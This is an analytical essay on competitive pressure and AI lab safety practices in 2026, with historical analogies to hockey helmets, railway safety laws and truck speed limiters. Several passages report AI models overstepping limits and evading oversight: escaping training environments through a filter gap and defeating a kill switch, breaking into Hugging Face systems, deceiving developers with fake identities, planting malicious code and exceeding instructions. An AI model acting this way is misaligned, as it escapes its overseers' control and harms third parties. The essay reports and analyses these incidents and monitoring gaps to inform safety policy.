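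Anthropic now revises its safety policy much more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the first 29 months, including version 3.0, and four more in the next four and a half months. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a policy that it revises every few weeks, although Anthropic may simply be learning faster.

### Less time for testing

The Decoder noted reports, published shortly before OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the update, OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

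Automation can make up for lost time when testers know what to look for, because a computer can run extra tasks quickly. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test with 500 tasks has a 39% chance of catching it, and a test with 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance. But extra tasks don't help if none of them could trigger the failure.

OpenAI met this problem in 2026, when it let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. This supports the critics of short testing, since the failures emerged through use over time, but several more months of the old tests might have missed them too.

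Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was at a much earlier stage of development, when no outside tester would normally have seen it.

Competition is a plausible reason for releasing models more often, which leaves less time to test each one. But OpenAI didn't give that reason, and its internal emails, unlike Boeing's, aren't public.

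### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for sale. The main reasons, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), were the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

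The announcement also revealed that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run, so a misbehaving model could continue for about an hour after detection.

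Anthropic didn't match the pause at first, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By late September, though, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

OpenAI paused a second time after another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that on September 20 a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap it found in the filter on internet address lookups, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

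OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Both pauses followed failures, so they show that OpenAI will accept delays after a visible accident, but not that it had kept an adequate safety margin beforehand.

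### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, so the tests apparently exposed a conflict between capability and safety.

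OpenAI's decision to cancel counts against the view that competition erodes safety, because the company had close rivals and no law seems to have required the cancellation. The decision came a day before its developer conference.

However, OpenAI may have held the agent back partly because of its buyers. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions can ruin the user's own work, which gave the company a commercial reason for restraint. A model that behaved well for customers but helped criminals attack strangers would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

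GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, also had safety problems. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day of the cancellation. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A company may find it easier to cancel a launch than to withdraw a product that people already depend on.

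### What the delays cost

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although some research continued during them and some work stayed on hold for longer. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab would accept a 25-day delay only if the delay cut the cumulative hazard by about 0.07. OpenAI may believe the pauses cut the hazard by that much. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to avoid another break-in, which could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Gan's model does not include customers.

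OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is twice the alignment tax that Leike thought might put off programmers, but it falls on OpenAI's own research, where he expected a company to tolerate far more.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited two months at most. If 100,000 subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan had left for those two months, OpenAI would have lost $40 million in revenue. The actual loss isn't public and could be far smaller or larger.

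In September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new Pro subscribers because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This made the delay less expensive, because a company that can't serve more customers loses less by postponing a model that would attract them. OpenAI also plans to build future versions on the same base model, so it will still benefit from much of what it spent on GPT-6.1.

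It isn't clear that rivals gained much. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but there seem to be no figures on how many did. Anthropic had slowed some of its own training, and its next Fable model came out in November, the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra. Business customers need time to change suppliers, so a month or two without a new model may not be long enough for many of them to leave.

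### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, before either of OpenAI's pauses. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model improved on finding flaws in practice.

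In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with the safeguards that annoyed many security professionals. The general public had waited about two months for a model of this class. Open-weight models took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the wait used up less than half of Anthropic's lead over them.

The race models can explain this restraint. In Armstrong's model, a team that is far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win, and Anthropic seems to have had an unusually large lead in hacking ability. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence that a company will hold back when its rivals are close.

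### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they depend on what the company shows them to judge how well it monitors that model in training.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's evidence on misalignment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

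If a company's models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, their safety margin shrinks as they become more capable. Competition to build more capable models can therefore reduce the margin even if the company doesn't weaken any of its safety measures.

The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. This time METR had much more non-public data, and it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had recently changed that threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the company's *Risk Report* (2026). The change may not have relaxed the threshold, but a company that both sets a threshold and decides whether its own model has crossed it can be lenient at either step.

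#### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently gained more access to AI companies. Six METR staff now have access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. After Anthropic promised this access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, which lasts only six weeks.

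| | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

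Altman's promise is some evidence for a race to the top, since OpenAI copied a rival's higher standard within weeks. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the access because nobody forced OpenAI to give it. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a commitment it made to the White House, so a wish to keep up with Anthropic isn't the only explanation.

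Under one important restriction, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a Boeing engineer had told an assessor working under this rule about the test pilot's 10-second response, the assessor could have published it only if Boeing confirmed it or the assessor found one of the internal documents. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which would make a refusal awkward for OpenAI.

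### Models that only employees use

A company can keep using a model that it withholds from customers. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

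Employees know more than outsiders about these models, and their doubts may make it harder for managers to approve a release. But staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this would give up sales but still benefit greatly from using the model to write code and help build its successor. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An agent with access to the company's own systems may have more opportunity to cause serious harm than one that answers customers' questions.

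Controls on internal use have already failed without outsiders noticing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which Anthropic's agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, which METR reviewed. In the same report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so it was an oversight and not a decision to save money. Staff hurrying to keep up with a rival may well make more such mistakes, but nothing published shows that hurrying was the cause here.

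### Which safety margins are most exposed

Competition has most clearly affected companies' safety promises. OpenAI's clause refers directly to rivals, and Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The evidence that competition has reduced actual precautions is weaker. It could explain the reports of shorter testing, but so could the more frequent improvements that OpenAI describes.

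Release decisions look the least exposed to competitive pressure, because customers, journalists, employees and governments all notice them. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A late release may therefore reflect a government request rather than the company's own restraint.

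Testing time is more vulnerable to competitive pressure, since customers see only the finished model and perhaps a summary of the results. A company can also shorten its tests gradually, and each cut may look harmless until the model fails in a way that a longer test would have caught.

Monitoring and controls on internal use are probably the safety measures most vulnerable to competitive pressure. They use computing power and researchers' time, they often protect people who aren't customers, and gaps in them have gone unnoticed for months. If monitoring adds a 20% overhead, as OpenAI estimates, a lab that switched it off could run about a fifth more of the previously monitored work with the same computing power. Customers wouldn't notice, and an assessor on a six-week visit might not either.

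## What happens when every competitor must pay the safety cost

If a law made every AI company monitor its models, no company could get ahead by switching its monitors off, but the monitoring would still use as much computing power as before. A common rule can remove the disadvantage of being more careful than rivals, but it may not reduce the other drawbacks of safety measures. Ice hockey players, railways and trucking firms have all faced rules of this kind, and AI companies proposed several for themselves in 2026.

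### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. His teammate Don Awrey vowed to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but he kept playing without one. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with this episode. Newsweek had reported that players were vain, feared ridicule and thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. In secret ballots, players almost always favoured such a rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

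Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 2 to a player, and a bareheaded player has an edge over a helmeted one that is worth 3 to him and costs his opponent 3. Your payoffs are then:

| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent goes bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| You wear a helmet | 2 | −1 |
| You go bareheaded | 3 | 0 |

Each player gains 1 by going without a helmet, whatever the opponent does, so both go without and end up with 0. A rule that makes both wear helmets gives each of them 2. Neither is at a competitive disadvantage under the rule, because going without a helmet only gave a player an advantage over the other.

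Now suppose helmets also make hockey less enjoyable for everyone who wears one, by 0.5. The rule is still worth 1.5 to each player. If the discomfort is 2.5, each player ends up at −0.5, worse off than without the rule, even though the rule removes the competitive penalty. The alignment tax can likewise include both a competitive penalty and a direct loss. A common rule can stop a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a patient who needs a drug that AI would have found sooner without the safety measures.

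The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 for players new to the league. Those already under contract could sign a waiver, and the last player without a helmet, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. But by 1979 most players already wore helmets by choice, which nobody in the table above would do. This may be partly because ridicule fades as more players wear them. If enough others wear a helmet, a player may prefer to wear one too, and then a rule is needed only to get past the early stage when few players wear one.

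Schelling asks how many of a group of competitors must cooperate before those who do are better off than if nobody did. Suppose each of ten AI companies can take a precaution that costs it 3 and is worth 1 to every company, itself included. If four take it, each of them earns 4 − 3 = 1, compared with 0 if nobody did, and the other six earn 4 each. Four companies could therefore sensibly sign an agreement to take the precaution, even while resenting the six outside it. With three or fewer signatories, those who signed would be no better off than if nobody took the precaution. If all ten signed, each would earn 7.

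### Couplers and brakes on American railways

Railway work was much more dangerous than hockey. To couple two freight cars, a man had to go between them while they were moving, and brakemen rode on top of the cars to work the brakes by hand. In 1889 coupling killed 1.73 of every 1,000 American trainmen, and falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions killed another 3.25, according to the economic historian Mark Aldrich.

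Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* counts 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars with his automatic brake by 1880. About three cars per locomotive was far too few for freight trains. Westinghouse adapted the brake to long freight trains around 1887, and at about the same time Ely Janney developed a coupler that locked when two cars met. Railways began to fit both after 1888, but by 1893 only about a quarter of their equipment had automatic couplers.

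Around 1900, employers had little financial reason to improve safety quickly. Only about half of fatal accidents at work led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

Railways also had a problem that hockey players don't, because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines and one railway's new couplers often met another's old ones. If a quarter of cars have automatic couplers and cars join at random, only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the joins are automatic at both ends. If half the cars have them, the share is 25%, and the full benefit arrives only when every car does. Air brakes raise a similar difficulty, because the air has to pass along the train from car to car. A railway that paid for the equipment alone therefore got only a small part of the benefit it would get once every railway had it.

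In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*), which gave railways until January 1, 1898 to comply. A later extension gave them until 1900, which Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats as a sign of the industry's power. Much of the law prescribed results. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* says a train needed enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Cars also had to couple automatically, and the industry had adopted Janney's design as its standard before the law passed.

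Aldrich's figures allow a rough assessment. The row for other causes is what remains after subtracting coupling and braking from the total.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Deaths from coupling fell by 55% and deaths from braking by 38%. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths came by 1895, well before the deadline, so the law doesn't explain the whole decline. Some railways would have kept fitting the equipment without the law, though by 1895 they knew they would soon have to.

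The total fell by only 14%, because deaths from other causes rose. This may be partly because 1895 was a slack year and 1901 a busy one, and railway work tended to become more dangerous when traffic was heavy. The railways may also have responded to the added safety by running trains harder, just as Peltzman claimed that drivers took more risks in safer cars. We can't separate these two effects using the available figures.

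Better brakes certainly allowed railways to run trains harder. A train's stopping distance rises with the square of its speed, so a train whose brakes are twice as strong can go about 41% faster and still stop in the same distance. Trains could also be longer, because the engineer no longer depended on how quickly a few men could move between hand brakes. Aldrich says the railways valued the new equipment for its productivity as well as its safety. In AI terms, the alignment tax was negative, but a railway got most of the gain only if its competitors fitted the equipment too. I would put more weight on this productivity gain than on the fall in deaths.

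The railway unions liked the act so much that they campaigned for more laws like it. Congress passed many rules on locomotives and freight cars after 1900, but Aldrich thinks their combined effect was small because they dealt with minor remaining risks. Making railways pay more for accidents seems to have worked better. A federal liability law of 1908 raised the cost to a railway of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and left the railway to decide how to prevent deaths. Employee death rates fell steadily after 1910.

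### Truck speed limiters

A speed limiter is an engine setting that stops a truck from going faster than a speed its owner has chosen. Many fleets use one voluntarily, mainly to save fuel. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so a truck uses about 25% less energy per mile to overcome it at 65 miles per hour than at 75. But a 600-mile trip takes about 9 hours 14 minutes at the lower speed, instead of 8 hours.

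Ontario has required limiters on most heavy trucks since 2009, set at 105 kilometres per hour (65 mph). The province later reported a large fall in speeding crashes in which truck drivers were at fault. But the law took effect during a recession, when there was less freight on the roads. A study for the US truck safety regulator found that trucks with limiters had markedly fewer of the crashes that a limiter could affect than trucks without them. But fleets that choose limiters may also hire calmer drivers, a problem that early research on air bags shared.

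The association that represents large American fleets asked in 2006 for a national rule limiting truck speeds, and many drivers who own their trucks opposed it. We would expect this split, because a fleet that already limits its trucks' speed pays nothing extra under such a rule, while its faster rivals lose their advantage. The drivers also argued that the rule could be unsafe, since a truck held to 65 mph among cars doing 75 may cause a different kind of crash. Federal agencies proposed a rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2025.

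### The employees' letter

These cases suggest that a common rule on AI should cover every developer whose carelessness matters. Outsiders should be able to detect violations, as a railway inspector can by checking a car's couplers. The rule should also specify the required result and let developers choose the method, whereas the seat-belt interlock rule prescribed the method.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 28, 2026, asked for the means to make such a rule. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later reached 1,224. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"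 the automation of AI research. Its only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The letter's signatories resemble Schelling's hockey players, who skated without helmets but voted to require them. However, signing requires little sacrifice, and the letter is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who would slow down, when, or by how much. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague".

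### A waiting period for new models

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In his second essay, in November, he proposed that a company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors be required to wait before using it to improve later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He called this a speed limit and opposed a general pause.

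Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the current speed, and a newly finished model would double that speed. If the company can use the new model immediately, the research takes 60 days. If it must wait 75 days, it does 75 days of the work at the old speed and the remaining 45 days' worth in 22.5 days. The total is 97.5 days, so the wait delays the next model by 37.5 days. If the new model made research five times as fast, the same wait would cause a delay of 60 days. The rule therefore hardly affects a company whose models do little to speed up research. It has its largest effect when AI is speeding up its own development, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

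The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a total of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models. If it kept to that throughout, the two delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks.

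The assumption about small improvements matters, because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten successive improvements of 10% would make a company's model 2.6 times as capable, but the company might argue that no single step was significant.

Breaches would also be hard to see from outside, because customers can't tell when a company uses a model to write research code. Amodei's plan addresses this by placing evaluators with roughly an employee's access inside every frontier company, and by letting the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. If the evaluators have full access and can publish what they find, a company would find it difficult to hide a breach of the waiting period from them.

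A waiting period alone doesn't require any particular safety result, so a company could spend the 75 days testing the model thoroughly or doing nothing. The requirement for risk assessments and outside testing is meant to put that time to use, but so far nobody can say what a test must find before the wait should end. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is cruder than a safety standard but much easier to measure. His group has also argued against making progress depend on safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough).

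### Limits on how capable a model may be

OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is based on capability instead of time. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI accepts that competition drives progress and gives people choice, but argues that cautious companies would fall behind without such limits, and says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

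The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 despite the large gain in ability. A limit would therefore have to depend on small differences in perplexity.

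*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the company's own scores, even though they help competitors see where it stands. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Perplexity misses what a model learns after its initial training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. Kaplan is therefore also concerned that if a rule capped only the initial training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. That may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable, because it rewards a model for whatever scores well. Perplexity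 is also easy to manipulate. Each company calculates it on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable, and a company with repetitive code would get a better score than another company with an equally good model. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could use awkward code to make its model score worse.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, and describes this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, since companies that couldn't improve one stage of training would work harder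 on the others.

OpenAI's plan does contain a rule about results. Companies wouldn't cross the first limit unless people could still monitor what the models do, but they could choose how to achieve this. Nobody has yet specified the test for this. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the plan is closer to an agreement that limits are a good idea than to an enforced rule.

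### The White House accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, unlike the rules Amodei wants. Amodei says it called for industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised. In December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later.

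This covers most of the leading American developers but leaves out some developers whose models matter, including all those in China. An auditor may be able to see a breach that customers can't. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and New York's car inspections show the risk of letting the tested party choose and pay the tester. The penalty for leaving is embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. That may deter companies that need government contracts more than one would expect, but do little to deter a company convinced that the prize is within reach.

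### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulation that would protect Anthropic. His most specific complaint, made in October, was about a draft bill in Congress that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

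He is right about the arithmetic. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost about $300,000 in ten years, and a fixed compute threshold will then cover companies with a few dozen employees. A law could easily avoid this by raising the threshold as frontier models grow, or by applying only to companies that spend more than a certain amount. Whether Anthropic accepted such a change would be better evidence of its motives than either side's essays are.

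Critics on the left share part of the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. If that is right, he has few allies so far in Congress or elsewhere.

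Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and as insisting that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Amodei would also let the government block Anthropic's own models.

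A safety rule can be worthwhile even if its supporters are self-interested. Large trucking fleets wanted speed limiters partly because the rule would slow their rivals, but it might still have saved lives. The hockey players who voted for helmets wanted to protect their own heads. Self-interest does justify keeping the companies away from details such as where the threshold is set and who licenses the testers, because those details can turn a sensible rule into a barrier to newcomers.

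### Developers abroad

Congress can't bind a Chinese laboratory the way the hockey league could bind all its players. In an example from Schelling's paper, if enough ships hunt whales without restraint, whalers who hold back gain nothing, however many of them there are, because the others will take the whales anyway. The outcome depends on how many whalers remain outside the agreement, however many have joined.

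Whether AI is like whaling depends on which harm a government fears. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If four of them adopt a rule that removes their share, the risk falls to 10%. Even if the fifth then hurries and doubles its own risk, the total is 20%, about half the original. A partial agreement looks much worse to a government that fears the fifth developer's success as much as an accident. That government will want its own companies to drop the rule as soon as the fifth developer comes close.

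How long a national rule could last therefore depends on the size of the American lead. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. That is only one skill, so the gap may not reflect the overall lead. If it does, the 3.5 to 5 month delay that Lifland expects from the waiting period would use up most or all of the lead. Developers who learn by copying American models would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did.

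Amodei would keep China behind by tightening export controls on chips while talking to it about safety, and he welcomes the two governments' new hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead would allow, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

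The disagreement over whether a domestic rule is enough is more about how hard alignment is than about China. If another six months of testing would make the next models safe, a domestic rule is enough. If it would take ten years, only an international agreement could help, and it would need a way to detect cheating because the countries involved would trust each other very little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications alone. They would enforce it mainly by limiting the size of training runs and tracking AI chips. Chips are bulky, expensive and made by very few companies, so they are easier to track than better training methods, which can be sent in an email.
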